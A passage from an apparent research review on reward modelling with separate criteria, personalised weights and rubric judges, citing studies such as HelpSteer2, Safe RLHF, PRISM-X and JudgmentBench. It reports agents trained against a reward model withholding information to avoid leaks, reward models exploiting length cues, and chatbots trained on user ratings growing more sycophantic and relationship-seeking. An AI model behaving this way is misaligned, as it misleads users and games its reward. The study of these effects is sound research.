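Tamber and colleagues trained small language models with two sources of reward. One was a reward model trained on labellers' preferences and leak labels. The researchers left out the omission labels because labellers had marked omissions on only 16.7% of messages, too few to learn from reliably. The other was an LLM judge that was given the labels and explanations for two earlier messages written for the same task before it compared new ones. The table gives the share of messages with leaks and omissions, as assessed by two stronger LLM judges.

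| Model | Before training: leaks / omissions | Trained with the reward model: leaks / omissions | Trained with the LLM judge: leaks / omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% / 49.4% | 35.1% / 60.1% | 40.8% / 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% / 41.2% | 46.8% / 59.3% | 41.2% / 48.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% / 53.4% | 27.8% / 62.4% | 28.6% / 51.2% |

The reward model made the agents leak less but omit more, partly because withholding information is an easy way to avoid leaks. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to focus on leaks. The LLM judge, which had access to the omission labels, reduced leaks while increasing omissions much less or not at all.

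We don't know how much the omission labels contributed to this difference, because no experiment removed only those labels. The judge also had the written explanations and human judgements about the task it was scoring, whereas the reward model had to generalise from other tasks.

LLM judges also agreed more in their evaluations of messages when they could read people's labels and explanations. Average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. Again, the researchers added the labels and explanations together.

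The separate categories were most clearly useful for measurement. Counting only leaks would have made the reward model look like a success, and counting only wins would not have shown why one agent's messages were better.

### Are separate ratings really separate?

Labellers asked for five ratings may not judge each criterion separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were suspiciously closely related. The officers seemed to be rating each quality partly by their general impression. A labeller who likes the long answer about the necklace might likewise give it 4 for correctness without checking what it says about silver.

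The next table gives each attribute's correlation with overall helpfulness in the two HelpSteer datasets. The last two columns show how well HelpSteer2's labellers agreed at first and in the final data, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
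|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

In HelpSteer2, the correctness and helpfulness ratings measure almost the same thing. Wang and colleagues say this is because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so helpfulness depended mostly on factual accuracy. This is a reasonable but partial explanation, since a wrong answer usually isn't helpful.

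The definitions also overlap. To get 4 for correctness, a response must include every necessary detail and fully complete the task, and a response that is irrelevant to the prompt gets 0. The 53-word necklace answer could contain no errors and still lose points for correctness because it omits useful advice, and that omission would lower its helpfulness score too. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the guidelines and would exist even if every labeller judged each attribute independently.

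A rough calculation suggests that labellers' errors are related as well. Suppose two labellers' ratings of the same attribute have a correlation of 0.79, about the level of agreement in the final data. The average of three ratings then has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

If labellers' errors on helpfulness were unrelated to their errors on correctness, we would expect the correlation between the average ratings for the two attributes to be at most about 0.92, even if the attributes themselves were identical. The actual correlation is 0.943. A halo effect would explain this, but so would ordinary oversights, because a labeller who misses a false claim will rate the response too highly on both attributes.

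Experiments that change one quality at a time give stronger evidence. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, for example, the tone of a response seems to have affected how crowdworkers judged its facts. To test HelpSteer2's attributes in the same way, a researcher could insert a false date into a clear response and check whether its coherence rating fell. Researchers could also have a different person rate each attribute, so that one person's general impression can't affect all the scores.

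Verbosity and complexity look more independent, perhaps because neither a high nor a low score is better. Wang and colleagues take the low correlation for verbosity to mean that length had little influence on labellers. But a correlation near zero can also arise if some people like long answers and others dislike them, or if everyone prefers a moderate length. Zhang and colleagues read the pairs on which HelpSteer2's labellers diverged, and the labellers often seemed to disagree over verbosity, so the correlation may be low because opposing preferences cancel out.

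PrivacyAlign's interface deliberately tied labellers' preferences to their leak labels. It warned them if they preferred the only message they had marked as a leak, or declared a tie between messages with different labels. They could dismiss the warning, and it must have caught some mistakes. But it also discouraged them from saying that a small leak was acceptable in a much more useful message, which is the kind of trade-off a developer would want to learn about.

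### Agreement and cost

HelpSteer2's choices and ratings began with similar agreement, with a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings. In the final data, kappa was 0.878 for choices and 0.791 for helpfulness. This gap doesn't show that choices are more reliable, because the researchers filtered choices and ratings differently. For choices, they kept the three most similar for each pair, removed pairs on which even these differed widely, and then removed pairs with an average close to zero. HelpSteer3-Preference's figure of 0.890 also comes after filtering. Such filtering can remove careless labels, but it also removes the diverging preferences that separate criteria might help to explain.

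Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low partly because labellers rarely mark an attribute. PrivacyAlign's labellers agreed on omissions 75.8% of the time, almost as often as on leaks (78.4%), but kappa was only 0.120 for omissions, compared with 0.558 for leaks. Labellers marked omissions on 16.5% of messages, so two people marking at random at that rate would already agree about 72% of the time. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this rarity. Still, their figures imply that when one labeller marked an omission, another marked one on the same message only about 27% of the time. Labellers couldn't see the files and emails the agent had read, so they could usually notice an omission only if the other message included the missing detail.

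The papers give only rough evidence of how much work and money it takes to record criteria separately. In HelpSteer2, an average of 3.41 labellers rated each response on five criteria, so each pair required about 34 ratings, compared with three or four choices if the same people had only picked a winner. NVIDIA and its supplier then excluded about half the labels they had collected. The PrivacyAlign researchers paid £10 an hour, or 25p for 90 seconds, and warned labellers who spent less than 90 seconds on a pair. Each pair required a choice, four yes-or-no labels and a written explanation, but the researchers don't say how long each part took.

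## How can training keep criteria apart and decide their weights?

If labellers have rated each criterion separately, a developer can train a reward model to predict those ratings and then combine them in a weighted sum:

r = Σ w_k r_k

Here r_k is a response's score on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the two necklace answers get the scores below, on a scale from 0 to 4. (The scores and weights are invented, and the weights are in the order of the columns.)

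| | Correctness | Detail | Brevity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Short answer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The winner changes although every score stays the same. If correctness keeps half the weight, the long answer wins whenever detail gets more than a third of the total weight. A criterion can also have a large weight but little influence on the result. Correctness has the highest weight in the first total, but the answers differ by only one point on it, so it changes the gap between the totals by 0.5. Detail changes it by 1.2.

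Separate scores make this trade-off visible, but somebody, or some training procedure, still has to choose the weights.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered it too rigid to use the same weights for every prompt. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, and for little when a student wants help with a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then receives the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1.

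The researchers trained ArmoRM in two stages. They started from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the 19 scores to ratings from eight datasets. They then froze those scores and trained only the gating network, using preference labels from ten datasets. If labellers tended to choose the more detailed response to a certain kind of prompt, the network learned to give detail more weight on similar prompts.

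Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity. Since the weights can't be negative, the gating network had no way to cancel this out, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted r_k = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_k so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose the long necklace answer scores 4 for both detail and verbosity, the short one scores 1 for both, and λ_k for detail is 0.5. Subtracting half of each answer's verbosity score from its detail score reduces the long answer's lead on detail from 3 points to 1.5. The same correction applies to every prompt, including those where the user needs a long answer.

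ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over the original model were on reasoning and difficult chat questions. But the comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings that weren't used to train the original model.

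The gating network estimates the weights that best explain labellers' overall choices on similar prompts, which doesn't settle how much each criterion should count either. If guidelines pushed those labellers towards long answers, the weights will favour long answers too. Because the network receives only the prompt, everyone who asks the same question about necklaces gets the same weights.

ArmoRM was the leading model on RewardBench when it came out, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), but later work has matched or passed it with less labelling. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to predict both which response labellers chose and HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. With a gating network on top, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.4 on RewardBench's four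 main categories, the same as ArmoRM. It used about 20,000 rated responses, compared with about 585,000 for ArmoRM.

The two tasks seem to help each other. A smaller model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings scored 66.0, and training the same network on 40,000 preference labels as well raised this to 79.9. So a developer who can afford only a few attribute ratings may be able to compensate by adding ordinary preference labels, which are cheaper to collect.

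Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used no attribute ratings. Their reward model, SARM, converts a response into tens of thousands of features, using the same technique that *What's In My Human Feedback?* used to find features in preference data. The score is a weighted sum of the few features that are active for that response. GPT-4o described the features afterwards. For example, a feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for offensive language had a negative weight.

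A developer can then change a weight by hand. When the researchers increased the weight of one safety feature, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other responses hardly moved. Those other responses included both bad responses to safety prompts and responses to unrelated prompts, so the test doesn't directly show how often the safer response now scored higher than the less safe one.

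SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for a strong ordinary reward model, which suggests that splitting the score into features needn't make it less accurate. But the right features to change are hard to find, because nobody designed them to match criteria. A criterion such as brevity might be spread over dozens of features or missing from them entirely.

### A limit instead of a weight

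For some criteria, it is easier to set an acceptable limit than to choose a weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set such a limit for harm and trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while staying below it.

The labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then compared the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question was how to become a serial killer, a well-organised and complete answer would win on helpfulness and a refusal would win on harmlessness.

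The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety marks trained a cost model, C, which gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The safety marks are essential because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so comparisons alone would give the developer no fixed point at which to set a limit.

The chatbot's training then aims to

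maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response and d sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, the researchers used a standard method that turns the limit into a penalty:

average of R − λ · (average of C + d)

The multiplier λ can't be negative, and it changes during training. If the chatbot's responses exceed the limit, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. Once they are within the limit, λ falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness.

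Training therefore still uses a weight, λ, but adjusts it to try to meet the limit the developer chose. If λ settled at 1.5, the chatbot would end up with the same objective as one trained with a fixed weight of 1.5 on harm.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low or high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. A fixed weight between the ones they tried may have worked better, but a developer would have had to train many chatbots to find it.

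After three rounds of training, the share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the chatbot as more helpful. Not all of this improvement is due to the method, because between rounds the researchers collected new prompts by looking for questions that still produced harmful answers. However, a chatbot trained on one overall choice per pair of first-round responses improved in helpfulness but much less in harmlessness.

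Labellers also agreed more when they judged the criteria separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Some of the disagreement about overall preferences probably arose because labellers weighed helpfulness and harm differently.

The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost. If three responses each have a cost of −2 and a fourth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the fourth response is clearly harmful. The researchers originally wanted every response to be safe, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

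Later work changes how the limit operates:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot will stay within the limit, and aims to provide such a guarantee with high probability.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's parameters alone and makes the trade-off while the chatbot is writing its response.
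- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows several limits at once, for example on toxicity, deception and privacy violations, and needs no reward model.

All of this work concerns harm, where a minimum standard makes sense. A limit is less natural for brevity, because a necklace answer that runs to 151 words instead of 150 harms nobody. A developer could still cap the average length of responses. The cap would act like a penalty on each word, so the chatbot would learn to write more on prompts where extra detail raises the score most. But it would still have no way to identify which of two people asking the same question wants the checklist.

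### Stating the criterion in the input

One approach is to give the reward model context as well as the prompt. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split preference modelling into two steps, first choosing a context, such as "the user wants a quick reply", and then scoring the responses given that context.

Pitis and colleagues proved that the error of such a system is never larger than the sum of two parts. Write Δ_c for the true gap in value between two responses in the correct context c, and put a hat on anything the system estimates. Then

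error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first part is the error the system would make if it had the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it picks the wrong context, ĉ.

Suppose someone asks about necklaces in passing, and the long answer is worth 2 points less to them than the short one. Given this context, the reward model estimates a gap of −1.5, so the first part of the error is 0.5. But if the system wrongly infers that the person wants a buying guide, it estimates a gap of +1, and the second part is 2.5. Most of the error then comes from misjudging the context. A note about what the user wanted would fix that, but more preference labels on the same pair wouldn't.

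A developer can shift difficulty between choosing the context and scoring the responses, but can't remove it. Without any context, all the error comes from scoring. If the context were as specific as "the best response is the 53-word one", scoring would be trivial, but choosing the context would be as hard as answering the question. The approach is most useful if a short description, such as a user's profile, settles many comparisons. The researchers found some support for this, though more specific contexts worked better.

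### A dataset in which every preference reverses

Scoring in context works only if reward models use the context. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 items, each with a prompt, two responses and a context. The items come in pairs, and the response preferred in one context is rejected in the other. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is preferred when the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other when it is the economic impact on the food industry.

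Anyone who ignores the context will therefore be right half the time. One version of the dataset states the criterion directly, and the other describes a scenario, such as a business competition, from which the reader has to infer it. The table shows how often several models chose the intended response.

| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
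| The same model, further trained on this kind of data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | – | 97% | 95% |

Even the ordinary reward model used the context without being trained to, and it did better when the criterion was explicit. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, and the researchers had designed the process so that people would agree with the answers. The items are therefore easier than many real comparisons, in which a user who wants an economic argument would also like it to be accurate.

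Models sometimes ignored a context that conflicted with their usual preferences. In one test, the researchers asked for examples of bad responses and told the models to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would mostly disagree with Arena's voters. The ordinary reward model still agreed with them 64.8% of the time, the version with further training 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

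The gains were also much smaller on real votes. For 1,000 Arena comparisons, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding this context raised the further trained reward model's agreement with voters only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the winner, agreement rose to 90.9%. Part of that increase is circular, since the context may have just described the winning response. Still, the results suggest that the reward model could use a good context, but that GPT-4 couldn't reliably infer one.

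Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, combined written contexts with separate scores that the system learns from ordinary preference labels. Their model has several scoring functions, and a network called a router decides how much each one counts for a given prompt. They then used a small number of comparisons with a stated context to adjust the router. After each comparison, the scoring functions that predicted the choice well gain weight:

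new weight ∝ old weight · e^(−loss / τ)

where τ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose one function favours detail, another favours brevity, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The user says they are in a hurry and chooses the short necklace answer. If the brevity function had given that choice a probability of 80% and the detail function 20%, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 when τ is 1. The router learns to produce these weights when it receives a similar context, so it can also handle new contexts.

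MiCRo performed about as well as methods that were given labels for the criteria. However, the researchers had made the criteria easier to separate. They turned ratings of individual attributes into preference labels, mixed the labels together and left out pairs on which every attribute favoured the same response. In ordinary preference data, the scoring functions may not match criteria that a person would recognise.

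### A different weight for each person

Users won't always say what they want, so a developer might try to learn each person's weights from their earlier choices. Movva and colleagues did this with Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies which labeller made each choice. For each feature of a response, they estimated the average weight and how much labellers varied around it.

Labellers differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The standard deviation of their weights was 0.42 for this feature and at most 0.22 for any other. Most labellers preferred lists, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Labellers also differed over whether a request for a draft should produce finished prose or a template.

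The researchers then tested whether adjusting only the weight on paragraphs would improve predictions. They fitted one set of weights to the less active half of the labellers. For each labeller in the more active half, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust that single weight, starting from the average so that one or two choices couldn't move it far. They then tested the predictions on that labeller's remaining conversations.

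With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%. It rose faster when the researchers picked conversations in which one response clearly used paragraphs and the other a list, because these reveal more about the person's taste. The average gain is probably small because most people already agreed with the average weight and many pairs don't differ in format. The change could matter more for someone who dislikes lists. The researchers only predicted choices, though, so the study doesn't show whether people liked a chatbot more after the adjustment.

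Kirk and colleagues tested that directly in *PRISM-X*, where the returning participants compared four chatbots based on Meta's open model Llama 3.1. One was adapted to each person's own ratings. It used the same parameters for everyone, but the researchers placed a short list of numbers learned for each person in front of the prompt.

People chatted with all four at once and then rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10, but did not actually pay. The table shows the differences from the original model.

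| Chatbot | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with numbers for each person | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. Adapting the chatbot to the individual added about 1.5 points and 10 cents a week. When people ranked the chatbots instead of rating them, the difference between the two trained versions was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits with earlier evidence: *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reanalysed the original PRISM data and found that personal information barely improved predictions.

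The small gain may partly reflect the study's design. The ratings were two years old, and each person had provided only a few conversations. People may also have raised the same topics as before, so the model trained on everyone's ratings could already have learned what people who ask about those topics tend to like. Descriptions in the prompt worked poorly in tests with small models and unoptimised prompts, so stronger models might use such descriptions better.

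Studies that replace people with a language model could easily overstate what personalisation achieves. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall ranking of the four chatbots but picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When it judged the participant's real conversations, it picked the favourite 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of cases.

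This is a reason for caution about another result from Pitis and colleagues. They found that 32 choices were enough to infer most of the useful information in a user's profile, but GPT-4 Turbo simulated all five users.

### Which weights should a chatbot learn from its user?

Not all the traits that people rewarded in *PRISM-X* were good for them. A language model scored the two chatbots trained on ratings about half a point higher for sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, than the other two. It also scored them 0.6 points higher for seeking a relationship, for instance by claiming shared experiences. At equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, which is more than the gain from adapting the chatbot to the person.

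The chatbot trained on everyone's ratings was also sycophantic, so learning individual weights didn't cause the problem. But it could make it worse, because a personal model can learn that a particular user always prefers to hear that they are right, while a pooled model learns only an average preference for agreement. Flattery may also build up over a conversation. In *PRISM-X*, more sycophantic replies tended to precede more sycophantic messages from the user, and vice versa.

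Kirk and colleagues worry that people could also become emotionally dependent on such chatbots and encounter a narrower range of views. Their experiment couldn't test this, since people spent under an hour on it. The risk of narrowing depends heavily on what the weights cover. A chatbot that learns which political arguments its user rewards may stop offering other arguments, while one that learns to write in paragraphs still gives its user the same facts.

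Movva and colleagues therefore propose that developers choose which features to personalise. A model free to adapt everything would probably predict choices more accurately. But when the total gain from personalisation is as small as in these studies, there is little reason to accept the risks of adapting a chatbot to someone's beliefs. The best features to personalise are length, format and technical level, because people disagree about them and a wrong guess does little harm. Correctness shouldn't be personalised, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether a user rewards it.

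Developers can also let users set these weights themselves. Someone who wants the 53-word necklace answer could choose short answers in a menu, and switch back when they need the checklist. Participants in *PRISM-X* were more comfortable with chatbots that learn from explicit ratings or stated preferences (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than with ones that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles (53).

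## Can written criteria replace the overall choice?

A developer who knows which criteria matter could write them down as a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it, instead of asking people to choose between responses. A language model usually writes the rubric for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The weighted average of the judge's marks then becomes the response's reward:

S = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

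Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is the response's mark on it, from 0 to 1. A rubric for the necklace question might look like this. (The criteria, weights and marks are invented.)

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no false claim about gold or silver | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Helps the user work out what the recipient would like | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes less than half a minute to read | 1 | 0 | 1 |
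| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.8 |

HelpSteer2 uses the same five attributes for every prompt, but a rubric can include criteria specific to a single prompt. The judge can also apply the rubric directly, so there is no need to train a reward model.

However, the wording of the criteria matters a lot. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a vague rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it may give a high mark to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics.

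The developer also has to find out which criteria people care about. Asking them is unreliable because people have limited insight into their own criteria, so several methods infer the criteria from choices people have already made.

### Recovering criteria from choices

An early method is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis and colleagues. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a given list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the choices and looks for the list:

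1. A language model reads pairs of responses and proposes principles that could explain which one won.
2. An embedding model groups similar principles together.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group.
4. It tests how well the remaining principles account for the choices.
5. It discards those that do badly.

The aim is to find a short list with which an LLM judge reproduces as many of the original choices as possible.

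Roy and colleagues compared this method with five others on four preference datasets. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset to find criteria and tested LLM judges on other pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced fewer than three principles per dataset on average, and judges that used them predicted 67.5% of the choices. The most accurate method used 20 criteria and reached 68.7%. A long list seems to add little to a few general principles when the same list is used for every prompt.

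Their own method has a model name 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ, then score both responses on each. It then merges similar criteria and favours those that come up often. But a criterion can distinguish the responses in many pairs without predicting which one was chosen. Roy and colleagues give length and brevity as examples. Many pairs may differ on either criterion, but the response that scores higher on it may be chosen only about half the time. When they kept only the criteria on which the chosen response usually scored higher, the judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

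Dropping a criterion from the rubric is sensible for predicting the average vote if it matches labellers' choices only half the time. But such a criterion may still decide every vote, as brevity does if half of labellers always want the short answer and the other half always want the long one. A developer who drops brevity may therefore lose the criterion most useful for adapting answers to individual users.

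### Writing criteria for each prompt

If people want brevity for some prompts and detail for others, one solution is to write a new rubric for each prompt. Lv and colleagues trained a model to do this for long research reports, using experts' choices between the two reports in each of 5,651 pairs.

The model reads a research question and writes several candidate rubrics, each with weighted criteria. An LLM judge uses each rubric to score both reports in the pair. The model gets a reward of +1 if the rubric gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. It also gets a reward for rubrics that another LLM judge rates as coherent, relevant and comprehensive, and a penalty for rubrics in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write rubrics that earn high rewards.

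The table shows how often each approach picked the report that most experts preferred, in pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions, written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 chooses between the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| The trained model writes a rubric for each question | 65.7% |

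The general rubric did no better than guessing. GPT-5's rubrics were hardly better than its direct choices, so most of the improvement came from training on the experts' choices. Without the reward for matching those choices, the trained model reached only 61.5%.

The rubrics may have more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest. The researchers consider 71.4% a practical upper limit because that is how often two experts agreed, but they tested the rubrics against the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's vote. If each expert independently picked the better report 83% of the time, two experts would agree in about 72% of cases, but a rubric that always picked the better report would match the majority in 92%.

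The rubrics were also useful for training. The researchers trained the same research system with different rubrics, and LLM judges graded its reports on a public benchmark. It scored 41.8 without this training, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the trained model's rubrics. However, the researchers didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same choices, so we don't know whether written criteria predict those choices better or worse than a single score would.

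### Contrasting the winner with the loser

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their rubrics with ordinary reward models. They argue that existing rubrics contain too many criteria. In one dataset, most rubrics had at least seven, and deleting one or two at random hardly affected the accuracy of a model trained on the rubrics.

Their method first has a large language model examine the chosen and rejected responses separately. The model selects the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and supports each judgement with a passage from the response. It then compares the two analyses and writes a few rules that explain why one response won. A judge applies these rules to the same pair, and the researchers discard the rules if the judge picks the rejected response. They used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write such rules, and another 3,000 to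 train a judge to apply them.

The table compares the accuracy of their 14-billion-parameter system with that of the ordinary reward model with the best average, which has 70 billion.

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward model | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 70.9% | 87.6% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 44.8% | 83.4% |
| RMB | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 81.4% | 88.3% |

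The ordinary reward model scored highest on RewardBench. The rules helped most on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which test whether a model relies on superficial cues such as length. The ordinary model did worse than guessing on these pairs, so it probably relied on them.

The systems used different base models and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The rule-writing model had also learned from a teacher with 235 billion parameters, whose judgement may account for part of the gain. A fairer test used the same 8-billion-parameter judge throughout. The judge averaged 76.4% without rules, 79.0% with rules that a model had learned to write in one step, and 85.8% with rules based on the contrast between responses.

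An example from RM-Bench shows both a benefit and a risk of written rules. A user asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. One response is a single complete sentence, while the other has headings and numbered lists but stops in the middle of a point. Without rules, the judge describes the long response favourably as comprehensive and misses that it is cut off. The rule-writing model produces two rules: the summary must not be cut off, and it must not include unrequested headings or bullet points. With these rules, the judge picks the short response.

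The first rule identifies a real fault, but the second is harder to justify because many executive summaries have headings. The rule-writing model reads both responses before writing a rule, so it can write one that suits the response it already favours. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the rules describe what the user wanted.

A model that writes its criteria before it reads any response can't do this. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *CE-RM* with the language model Qwen3-Max, which gave each response a separate score.

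| How the model scored responses | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| New criteria for each response | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| One set of criteria per prompt, written in advance | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

If a judge marks one answer for detail and another for brevity, the two scores aren't comparable. Using the same criteria for every response helped most on RM-Bench, which has six responses per prompt, and least on RewardBench, which has two. Comparable scores matter in training, where the chatbot often generates several responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores.

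### Lawyers with and without a rubric

All of these tests use models as judges, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics help human experts in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10) and gave them 30 tasks typical of large commercial law firms, such as drafting arguments against an opponent's brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

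The researchers needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on either method, so they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to do each task at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompts varied six qualities together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. Claude wrote 50 versions at each level.

For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

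| | Direct comparison | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the document from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the planted order, after combining lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the three levels correctly on every task. Individual choices were only moderately accurate, but combining them tended to cancel out their errors. Combining rubric scores helped much less. If a rubric doesn't measure the planted qualities, adding more scores makes its ranking more precise but not more accurate.

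The rubrics did cover many of these six qualities. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 80% of the items matched one of the six, mostly completeness. But the items rarely distinguished between documents from different levels. When the researchers compared such documents on one positive criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing the penalties for faults made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. More discriminating rubrics might have done better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

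The time saving also depends on the number of documents. Three documents require three scores or three comparisons. Ten documents require ten scores, but comparing every possible pair would take 45 comparisons. (A developer can compare only some of the pairs and estimate the rest with a Bradley–Terry model.)

Eight language models also recovered the planted order better by comparing documents directly than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level document 89.0% of the time by direct comparison and 46.5% of the time with the rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the rubrics' penalties were part of the problem, because higher-level documents earned more points but also lost more.

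These results are hard to interpret mainly because the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer document would have appeared almost perfect. To separate the effects of level and length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-level document to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent document's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

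The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

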